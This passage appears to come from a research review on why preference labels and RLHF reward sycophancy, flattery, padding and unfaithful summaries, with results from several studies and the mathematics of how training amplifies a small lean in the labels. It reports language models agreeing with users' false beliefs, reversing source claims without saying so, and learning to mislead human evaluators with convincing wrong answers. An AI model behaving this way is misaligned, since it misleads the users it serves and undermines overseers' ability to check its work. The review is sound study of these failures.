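|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |

The paper gives the results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. For MFA readers judging the style of fine-tuned imitations, the ratio is 8.16, which means they chose the AI passage about 74% of the time, or 2.85 times as often as the human one. The ratio is larger than 2.85 because it divides the odds of choosing an AI passage (74 to 26) by the odds of choosing a human one (26 to 74), which is the same as squaring 2.85 and gives about 8.1. We converted the ratios for the prompted models to percentages in the same way.

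MFA readers judged the human passages to be of higher quality than those from the prompted models, but general readers judged the reverse. A reward model that reproduced the MFA readers' choices would score the AI passages 1.02 below the human ones, while one that reproduced the general readers' choices would score them 0.30 above. The general readers split almost evenly on which passage was closer to the author's style, even with the original in front of them, so they did not knowingly choose the less faithful one. If the MFA readers were right about style, the general readers rewarded a departure they had not noticed, much as crowd workers missed translation errors that professionals caught.

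No independent measure of style confirms that the MFA readers were right, and they may have favoured writing by people with the same training. There is some evidence of what they disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, identified 97% of the prompted passages. MFA readers chose a passage less often when Pangram rated it more likely to be AI-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. General readers did not mark down passages that Pangram detected.

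Fine-tuning removed most of these signs. Pangram identified only 3% of the fine-tuned passages as AI-written, and both groups now found the AI imitation better written and closer to the author's style. These labels do not reward a departure from the target, because readers preferred the passage they judged more faithful. The MFA readers favored the AI passages more strongly on fidelity (74%) than on quality (58%). The improvement came from training on the authors' own words rather than on readers' preferences, so matching the target more closely made the writing more popular.

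Fine-tuned imitations won more than half of the choices on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. Compared with prompting for the same authors, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of choices by a median of 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality. But each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, which was compared with three human imitations, so the results are based on only 30 AI texts. The models were also fine-tuned on each author's complete works, while the human writers had received 20 excerpts.

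The losing passages were also imitations. Readers saw the author's original only as a guide to style and never chose between it and an AI passage, so the study can't show that they would prefer an imitation to the original. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 people compared AI passages with human ones, and 54% preferred the AI passages, close to the general readers' 57% for prompted models.

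Readers disagreed a great deal, which such averages don't show. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, general readers scored 0.08 when judging the quality of prompted passages against human ones, and MFA readers scored 0.41. For passages from fine-tuned models, the scores were 0.12 and 0.67. If a developer collects one label per pair from general readers, each label will therefore depend mostly on who judged the pair, and the developer will find the lean towards AI prose only by averaging many judgments.

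## Do raters of chat assistants prefer wrong, flattering or padded answers?

A chat assistant should give an answer that is true and suits the person who asked. Raters usually have no reference answer, and they often compare two replies to a question they could not answer themselves. Agreement with the user adds a difficulty, because it is an error when the user's claim is wrong, even if it is pleasant to read, but appropriate when the claim is right. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for agreeing with a user when the facts or the situation require correction.

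Early chat assistants often agreed with users who were wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The developers had tuned all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers checked whether the preference labels had contributed to this behavior.

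### What predicts a rater's choice

They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Its crowd workers chose the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request themselves. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, compare 15,000 pairs of these replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature got the value +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were about equal. The researchers then fitted the formula

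P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃), where σ(x) = 1/(1+exp(−x)).

Here φ is the value of a feature and α is its weight. A Bayesian method estimated the weights by first assuming that each was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then revising that assumption based on the labels.

The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the features capture almost everything a much larger model could learn from these labels.

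Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56% (a weight of 0.24), but a reply that leads on three features with that weight would win 67% of the time.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a sixth of the data left out, and with one feature left out at a time. Agreement remained among the best predictors but was not always the best. In some versions the best predictor was how authoritative a reply sounded, which the instructions to GPT-4 described as confident, commanding or forceful writing that may lack nuance. Raters therefore seem to prefer a confident tone even when GPT-4 rated the replies as equally truthful, although GPT-4 will have missed some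 errors.

The HH-RLHF labels clearly reward agreement with the user, but the regression doesn't show how much of that agreement was unwarranted. For the agreement feature, GPT-4 judged which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user asks for a vegetarian dinner, a rater should prefer a recipe for lentil soup to one for roast chicken. The feature counts that choice together with one in which a rater rewards a reply for agreeing that vaccines are dangerous.

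### Separating deserved from undeserved agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, made that distinction in three datasets. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, a website where people write their own prompts and vote between two replies, usually from different models, and Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries each chose the best of four replies. They kept only conversations in which the user made at least one claim. They split each four-way choice into three pairs, each with the chosen reply and one of the others.

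A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the replies in two steps. It first classified each of the user's claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then scored how the reply treated the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Together, the two judgments determine whether the reply is flagged for unwarranted agreement. A reply can be flagged even if it doesn't say the user is right. In one of the study's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the reply calls the science "complex and still debated". The grader should flag this because the reply presents settled evidence as uncertain.

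| Dataset | Margin | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. It would be zero if raters ignored agreeableness, and ties, in which both replies are equally agreeable, bring it closer to zero. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena only because fewer of its pairs are tied.

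These margins include cases where the reply was right to agree with the user. The flag for unwarranted agreement better measures whether labels reward errors, because it identifies mixed pairs, in which only one reply agrees when it should not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also flagged replies that made the opposite mistake of challenging a claim they should have accepted. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

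| Dataset | Pairs with one wrongly agreeing reply | Raters chose that reply | Pairs with one wrongly objecting reply | Raters chose that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 15.2% | 58% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 19.7% | 55% | 8.5% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 13.1% | 50% | 2.8% | 39% |

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters chose the reply that wrongly agreed with the user slightly more often than the alternative. Each dataset has over 2,500 such pairs, so chance would explain a difference of only about 2 percentage points. A reward model that reproduced these choices would score the wrongly agreeing replies 0.32 higher in HH-RLHF and 0.21 higher in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, raters showed no preference either way, which is still a poor result if the labels are meant to train a model to correct people.

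Raters were more decisive about replies that objected without good reason, choosing them only 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena. Part of the general preference for agreeable answers therefore comes from people rightly rejecting replies that dispute sound claims. A developer who trained a model simply to agree less would also make it less likely to agree with sound claims.

### How far to trust the automated grader

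Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies by hand and discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 replies, or 92%. On the other 24, it flagged a reply that the majority had accepted, so it was stricter than the researchers. It was also right on 92.9% of another 99 examples, which five experts had labelled.

Both checks concern the yes-or-no flag, not the score from 0 to 6 behind the margins. The only evidence on that score is a comparison between models, in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models grade many of the same pairs. Any two of the three models gave the same verdict (one reply more agreeable, or a tie) in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The overall margins were much more consistent. Depending on the grader, they ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points for HH-RLHF, from 8.6 to 10.2 for Chatbot Arena and from 1.5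 to 3.4 for Community Alignment.

The figures are thus fairly good evidence that raters lean towards unwarranted agreement, but they could put the size of that lean too high or too low. Random mistakes by the grader would push the shares towards 50%, so the true lean may be larger than the figures suggest. If the grader marks deserved agreement as unwarranted, it counts some good choices as bad, and the true lean is smaller.

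### Why the three datasets differ

The margins vary a great deal with the kind of claim the user made.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
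| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the first two rows, agreement is the right answer, and raters in all three datasets preferred it. The last row is the most worrying, because when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, they preferred the more agreeable reply by a wider margin than in any other row. For such claims, HH-RLHF raters preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly, and Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

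The study gives no error ranges for these rows, only that each has more than 100 pairs. Even with just over 100, a margin of 23.4 would have a standard error of about 7 points and would be clearly above zero. But with as many ties as Community Alignment has, it would take roughly 2,000 independent pairs to distinguish its margin of −2.3 from zero, and so narrow a category probably has fewer. It is therefore safer to say that Community Alignment shows no preference for agreement with these claims than that its annotators preferred to see them corrected. The rows also mix different kinds of claims, because the grader classed each conversation by its weakest claim, and the average conversation contained two or more.

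Users who wanted to hear that they were right account for some of the pattern. The grader rated how open each user seemed to criticism. For valid claims from the least open users, the margin was +21.8 in Chatbot Arena, +19.3 in HH-RLHF and +8.6 in Community Alignment. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the margin was −3.5. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so this probably reflects what people want to hear about their own claims. How much the user had at stake had no consistent effect, since the margin rose from 7.8 at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

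The comparison cannot show that Community Alignment's margins are small because of how its labels were collected, since the datasets differ in much more than protocol. About 92% of HH-RLHF conversations contain a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appear in 37% of Community Alignment conversations but only 10% of those in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter picks a personal favourite, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. They recommend more representative groups of annotators, which may be good advice even though this comparison cannot establish it.

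Comparing claims of the same kind, as the table does, removes some of these differences, but not the differences between the replies. Two models that compete in Chatbot Arena may differ in knowledge and tone as well as agreeableness, so a voter may choose the more agreeable reply because it is also better informed. In Community Alignment, the replies were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, so annotators had fewer chances to show a preference for agreeableness or against it. To isolate the effect of the protocol, researchers would have to show the same pairs to different groups, as the customer-service study of synthetic speech did.

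Language does not explain the gap, because the overall margin in the English part of Community Alignment was +0.7, even smaller than in the whole dataset. The dataset's annotators were also not uniformly resistant to flattery. Among those in the United States, the margin was −14.2 for contested claims that users made about themselves but +10.1 for invalid factual claims. The second figure is uncertain because its 375 pairs come from only 125 four-way choices, but it is a reason not to treat this dataset as a model of labels that reward correction.

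Preference labels that favor sycophantic answers are not necessarily where a model's sycophancy starts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that in three families of open models, most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training, which increased it in only 4 of 9 comparisons.

### Comfort and flattery in personal advice

Requests for advice often contain no checkable claim, but a reply can still flatter the user by excusing what they did or accepting a one-sided account of a quarrel. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this social sycophancy and defines it as excessive protection of the user's self-image. The paper measures five forms: emotional validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, advice that leaves the situation unchanged, and acceptance of the user's assumptions. On about 3,000 requests for advice,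 eight language models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's assumptions in 90%, compared with 60%.

The researchers then looked at 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions or to suggest only ways of coping. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a later version of the study covers four datasets and still finds slightly higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred replies.

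Raters favoured the two forms that concern the wording of the advice, while the two that concern its substance made no difference. Comforting words are usually a permitted variation. Reading that the feeling is understandable may well help someone who is anxious about an unanswered message, and the practical advice can be just as good either way. These labels therefore give a developer a reason to make an assistant gentler, but they are weak evidence that raters want it to endorse a bad plan.

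In two experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people rate replies more highly when the replies take their side. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the writer and read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the model to side with the user and another not to.

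| Rating from 1 to 7 | Effect of flattering replies, imagined conflict | Effect of flattering replies, own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering versions about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted them more and were more willing to use them again. But the replies changed people's opinion of their own conduct in the conflict two to three times as much as their rating of the reply. A developer who looked only at the quality ratings would see a modest improvement and miss this larger effect.

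The imagined conflicts are better evidence of a preference for wrong answers, because the forum's verdict is an independent, though imperfect, standard of who was right. In the second experiment, nobody established who was right, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous situations, so siding with the user will sometimes have been fair.

Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so neither experiment was a paired comparison. The flattering model mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, significantly less often. Someone who reads only the flattering reply may not notice the omission, but might if the other reply were beside it. The ratings are therefore more like the thumbs-up a user gives at the end of a conversation than a label from a paired comparison, and they don't measure how often people would choose the flattering reply if they saw both.

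### Persuasive answers to false beliefs

Factual claims allow a more exact test because a researcher can choose ones known to be false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a user state each one and ask for a comment. A language model wrote one reply that agreed persuasively with the misconception and another that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. For each pair, five crowd workers said which reply was better.

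The agreeing replies had an advantage because the researchers told the model to deceive people subtly, had it write 4,096 versions, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They also did not allow the crowd workers to look anything up. But the test was not designed around workers who held the misconceptions themselves, so the workers had less reason to feel flattered than a real user would. The test shows how well people without special knowledge can recognise a skilful falsehood, but gives little evidence of how often they meet one in ordinary labelling.

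People preferred the correction on the whole, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Sharma and colleagues sorted the claims into eight levels by how likely the language model Claude 2 rated each to be true. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun looks yellow from space. Most people already know that the first is false, but many can judge the second only by which of the two replies argues more convincingly.

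This fits the evidence from translation, where crowd workers overlooked errors that professionals caught, but people who noticed a blatant error almost never preferred the output containing it. The crowd workers here can't have chosen answers out of a wish to be flattered, because the mistaken user was someone else. They seem to have wanted the truth and sometimes failed to recognise it. Letting raters check the facts might help more than asking them to put accuracy first.

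The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI-generated labels for harmlessness. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but at the hardest level it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. That level has about 33 misconceptions, so the 95% range is roughly 28% to 62%. This result describes the reward model rather than the raters, and a reward model can exaggerate the leanings in its labels.

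Some of those apparent failures may have been correct choices. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of the misconceptions they used could turn out to be true, and sorting by Claude 2's opinion would tend to put such claims at the hardest level. That level includes the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that people eat worse than they used to because of processed food. Both are at least arguable, so a rater who preferred the reply that agreed with one of them did not clearly make a mistake.

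### When a longer answer is better

The same experiment gives some evidence about length. Sharma and colleagues tested both corrections with explanations and bare ones, such as "I don't think that's right." The reward model scored the persuasive false paragraph above the best bare correction 95% of the time, but usually scored it below a full paragraph of correction. The crowd workers did not see the bare corrections, so this evidence about length concerns only the reward model.

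When the correction grew from a sentence to a paragraph, it became longer but also gave reasons, which is a real improvement. For example, one misconception in the test is that you should wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. A user who believes this after hearing it many times needs more than a flat denial, and an explanation gives them grounds to act on the correction. A label that favours the explained correction therefore rewards a better answer. Adding three sentences that praise the user for asking such a careful question would make the reply longer but no more useful, so a label that favoured the praise would reward padding.

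Neither of the large analyses of preference data can separate a preference for agreement from a preference for length. The 23 features in the HH-RLHF regression include how concise, thorough and structured a reply is, but not its number of words. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared replies without matching their lengths. If agreeable replies also tend to be longer or better laid out, some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for length or layout. If replies that correct the user tend to be longer because they need more explanation, a preference for length could instead hide some of the preference for agreement.

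In OpenAI's study of Reddit post summaries, controlling for length removed about a quarter of the tuned model's lead over the human writers. That figure doesn't carry over to chat, where replies don't have a summary's length limit and a user may want either one word or a page of instructions. A test for chat would give raters two versions of a reply with the same claims and reasons, one of them padded with repetition or praise. It would also need pairs in which the longer version adds a reason or a necessary warning, since a rater who prefers the longer reply only in these pairs is judging well. The same design would work for headings and bullet points, which can make instructions easier to follow but add nothing to a single fact.

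## How does a small lean in the labels grow during training?

When only one of two chat replies wrongly agreed with the user, the raters behind HH-RLHF chose that reply 58% of the time. A lean of a few points in such labels can become a strong habit in a model trained on them, because the harder the developer pushes for a high score from the reward model, the more training favours the kind of answer that raters preferred.

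In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace a lean from the labels to the reward and then to the trained model. They study sycophancy, but most of the mathematics applies to any departure from the intended target that raters tend to favour. They consider one prompt at a time, in which the user states a false belief. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that it probably can. Each answer from the model either agrees with the user or corrects the mistake, and a mixed pair contains one of each.

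### From labels to reward

Let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. The log-odds of that choice are ln(P/(1−P)), which is 0 if P is 50%, 0.405 if P is 60% and −0.405 if P is 40%. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over all mixed pairs, giving more weight to answers that the base model (the model before preference training) produces more often.

The mean reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus the average reward of the corrections. If the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce the raters' probabilities exactly, this gap equals the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer. In that case, if raters choose agreement in 60% of every kind of mixed pair, the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.405 higher than corrections on average.

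The gap can be smaller if the raters' choices don't fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues prove that it is at least

B − ε/(δ(1−δ)).

Here B is the average log-odds, ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ. If the errors average 2 percentage points and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the gap can fall short of B by at most 0.02/0.09, or 0.22. A 60% lean towards agreement still guarantees a positive gap, but a 55% lean, with log-odds of 0.20, does not. The paper also constructs a set of inconsistent preferences in which the average log-odds are 0.32 but the gap is −0.07, so a lean towards agreement in the labels can produce a reward that slightly favours correction.

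### From reward to outputs

In the usual form of RLHF, the developer wants a high reward but doesn't want the model to change too much. Training therefore maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the trained model gives every answer the same probability as the base model and grows as the two differ. β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes it cheaper to move away from the base model in search of reward. The best solution gives each answer y the probability

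trained(y) = base(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Suppose also that raters choose agreement in 60% of mixed pairs, and that the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.405 higher than every correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.405β), or 1.5^β. The last column of the table is for a base model that agrees only 1% of the time.

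| Optimisation pressure β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% | 37% |

At β = 10 the model almost always agrees, although the raters chose against agreement in 40% of pairs. If they had chosen agreement in only 55% of pairs, the model would still agree 76% of the time. Training amplifies good judgment as well as bad. If the raters had chosen agreement in 40% of pairs, training would have cut the model's agreement from 30% to 5% at β = 5.

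The effect of each β value in the table depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. The table therefore can't show how much amplification to expect in a particular commercial model.

Shapira and colleagues also give a general result for any reward and any feature of an answer. Let g be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. The change in the average of g is

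trained average of g − base average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the base model's answers. In words, agreement increases exactly when the agreeing answers tend to have larger weights exp(βr) than the corrections. In the example with β = 1, the weights can be set at 1.5 for agreement and 1 for correction, because only their ratio matters. The covariance is then 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105, and Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. Dividing gives 0.091, which takes agreement from 30% to 39%.

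The product, here 0.3 × 0.7, is largest when the base model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confident knowledge effectively protects a base model. The last column of the table supports this for weak pressure, but at β = 10 even a 1% rate of failing to correct the user grows to 37%.

The example gives all agreeing answers the same reward, but the result also holds if answers earn different rewards for clarity and detail, as long as these rewards vary in the same way among agreeing answers and corrections. Every agreeing answer's weight is still 1.5^β times that of a correction of equal quality, so the odds of agreeing rise by the same factor as before.

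A developer can also use a reward model without training on it. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Sharma and colleagues did this with N = 4,096 to find persuasive defences of misconceptions. N takes the place of β in this method. In the example, best-of-N returns a correction only if all N answers are corrections, so the chance of an agreeing answer is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 30% for N = 1, 76% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8.

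The size of the lean doesn't appear in that calculation. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so if answers differ only in agreement, a 51% lean among raters does as much harm as a 90% lean. In practice answers also differ in other ways, and a larger reward for something else will often outweigh a small reward for agreement.

### Why a majority need not decide

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that scores it lower on average. Suppose agreement wins 60% of comparisons in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs and only 1% in the remaining tenth. It then wins 54% of comparisons overall (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1%), but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09 (0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595)). The few lopsided pairs outweigh the many slight wins because a 1% win rate requires a very large difference in score.

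The average log-odds determine the direction of the change only when optimisation pressure is weak. Under stronger pressure, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so two sets of answers with the same figures of 54% and −0.09 can move in opposite directions.

In the first set, every correction scores 0. Nine-tenths of the agreeing answers score 0.405, and the other tenth are terrible and score −4.595. Training soon removes the terrible answers, which leaves the agreeing answers that raters slightly prefer to corrections. Agreement starts at 30% and is lower than that only while β is below about 0.1. It reaches 37% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 10, almost as high as it would be without the terrible answers.

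In the second set, all agreeing answers score 0. Nine-tenths of the corrections score −0.405, and the other tenth are excellent and score 4.595. Training now shifts the model toward the excellent corrections, and agreement falls to 4% at β = 1. A developer who knows only how often agreement wins, or only the average log-odds, can't tell these cases apart. Having some outstanding faithful answers in the training data helps far more than having some terrible unfaithful ones.

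### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions from an evaluation set by Sharma and colleagues, adding a line in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's earlier reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. The reward models then scored all 128 answers.

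On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the mean reward was higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user tentatively suggested one. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The models favoured correction on the other prompts, so the test doesn't show that they prefer sycophantic answers overall.

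The researchers then tested the predicted direction on a separate language model. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative gap. The same reward model had measured the gap and selected the answers, so this mainly confirms that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second model also agreed with users more often after RLHF than before it, but this comparison covers only one pair of models and can't show which part of the training was responsible.

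The two instructions may have changed more than whether the model agreed with the user. One was never to acknowledge that the user might be wrong, and the other was to recheck carefully, so the agreeing answers may also have sounded more confident or encouraging. Shapira and colleagues note that some of the measured gap could be a preference for that style, and that they did not control for length.

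Some of the prompts also had no false belief to correct. In one, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue. The paper also lists a type of prompt in which the user suggests the correct answer, and there the reward model should favour agreement. Such prompts would make 30–40% an overestimate of how often the reward favours an error.

The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect training. Real training stops early and uses a network that can't set each answer's probability separately, so the formulas predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

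### Do reward models exaggerate the lean?

So far the reward model has reproduced the raters' lean exactly, and only the optimisation has amplified it. A reward model could also increase the lean before optimisation begins. If raters choose complete answers, and complete answers are usually longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. OpenAI's reward model for summaries similarly favoured longer summaries more strongly than people did.

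Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, turn them into lists, add jargon, flatter the user or make vague claims. It then rewrote these versions back towards the original style, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

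The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. This figure overstates the models' error, because a majority of three people is an unreliable standard. If 60% of all people would prefer one of two answers, a majority of three randomly chosen people will still vote for the other 35% of the time. A perfect reward model would therefore conflict with the recorded majority in 35% of such pairs.

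How often a reward model favors a feature can also overstate how strongly its scores favor it. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer used jargon, human raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score jargon 0.18 higher, so in pairs that differ only in jargon, it would score the jargon version higher every time.

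The direction of the preferences is better evidence. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs. The reward models tended to give higher scores to features that people, on the whole, slightly disliked, which would not happen if the models had learned the raters' preferences exactly. The differences were especially large for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

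Before any correction, however, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, and they chose lists about as often. The commercial models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge to avoid sycophancy could therefore increase it.

Pairwise labels can also miss a problem that appears only when a feature becomes common. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. Its frequency rose from about 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Two researchers found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, but each found at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers. Raters and open reward models favour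 answers with the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers rewards the phrase each time but doesn't capture how tiresome it becomes across a whole text. This is a conjecture, since nobody knows how much of each paper a model wrote, but it describes how labels could go wrong even when each one is reasonable.

### Summaries that contradict their source

Preference training can also make a model less faithful to a source text. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair had the same wording, except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made a conflicting claim. The target was faithfulness to the document, so a summary could add a separate note of disagreement but could not change the claim. The researchers measured how much less often a model reported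 the claim faithfully when it conflicted with the model's beliefs.

| Model | Gap before preference training | Gap after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 points | 24.7 points |

The preference training here was DPO, as in the speech restoration study, and it also changed the kind of error the model made. On safety-related documents, Tulu-3 70B reversed the claim without telling the reader in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after.

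These models are weak evidence about human raters because, according to Zamaraeva and colleagues, Tulu-3's preference labels came from AI judges. Part of the gap also arose before preference training. When Zahraei and colleagues trained a model themselves, the gap was 9.7 points after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and DPO raised it to 21.8. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy in open models predates preference training. The gap before DPO also fits the covariance formula, since training on a reward can only spread a habit that the base model already has.

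To test whether the preference signal was responsible, the researchers wrote faithful and unfaithful responses from fixed templates, which kept length and fluency the same, and scored them with Tulu-3's reward model. The model scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety-related ones. It seemed to reward faithfulness, but less strongly on the safety-related topics, where the trained models were least faithful.

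They then repeated the test with summaries that the models had actually written. On safety-related documents, the preference for faithful responses disappeared. The unfaithful summaries scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Zahraei and colleagues explain that the reward model scored the real unfaithful summaries highly because these corrections were fluent and well organised, while the unfaithful templates were crude.

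The templates better isolate the effect of faithfulness, but training acts on the answers a model writes. If a model's unfaithful summaries are usually its most polished ones, a reward for polish will make the model less faithful, even though the reward model prefers a faithful summary when all else is equal. A developer who tests a reward model only on matched pairs could miss this. The same concern applies to the 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers in Shapira and colleagues' test, because the models wrote them on instruction.

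### When training makes errors harder to see

The calculations above treat the raters' lean as fixed, but training can change it by changing the answers they see. If raters can't check everything, they give low scores to wrong answers with visible mistakes, so training removes those and leaves the wrong answers that look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long text, or its solution to a programming problem, was correct. RLHF made the outputs more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

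The raters were trying to find the correct answers, so they probably missed the errors, as the crowd workers who scored translations did. Collecting new labels on the trained model's outputs may not fix the problem, because the same raters now miss more of its mistakes.

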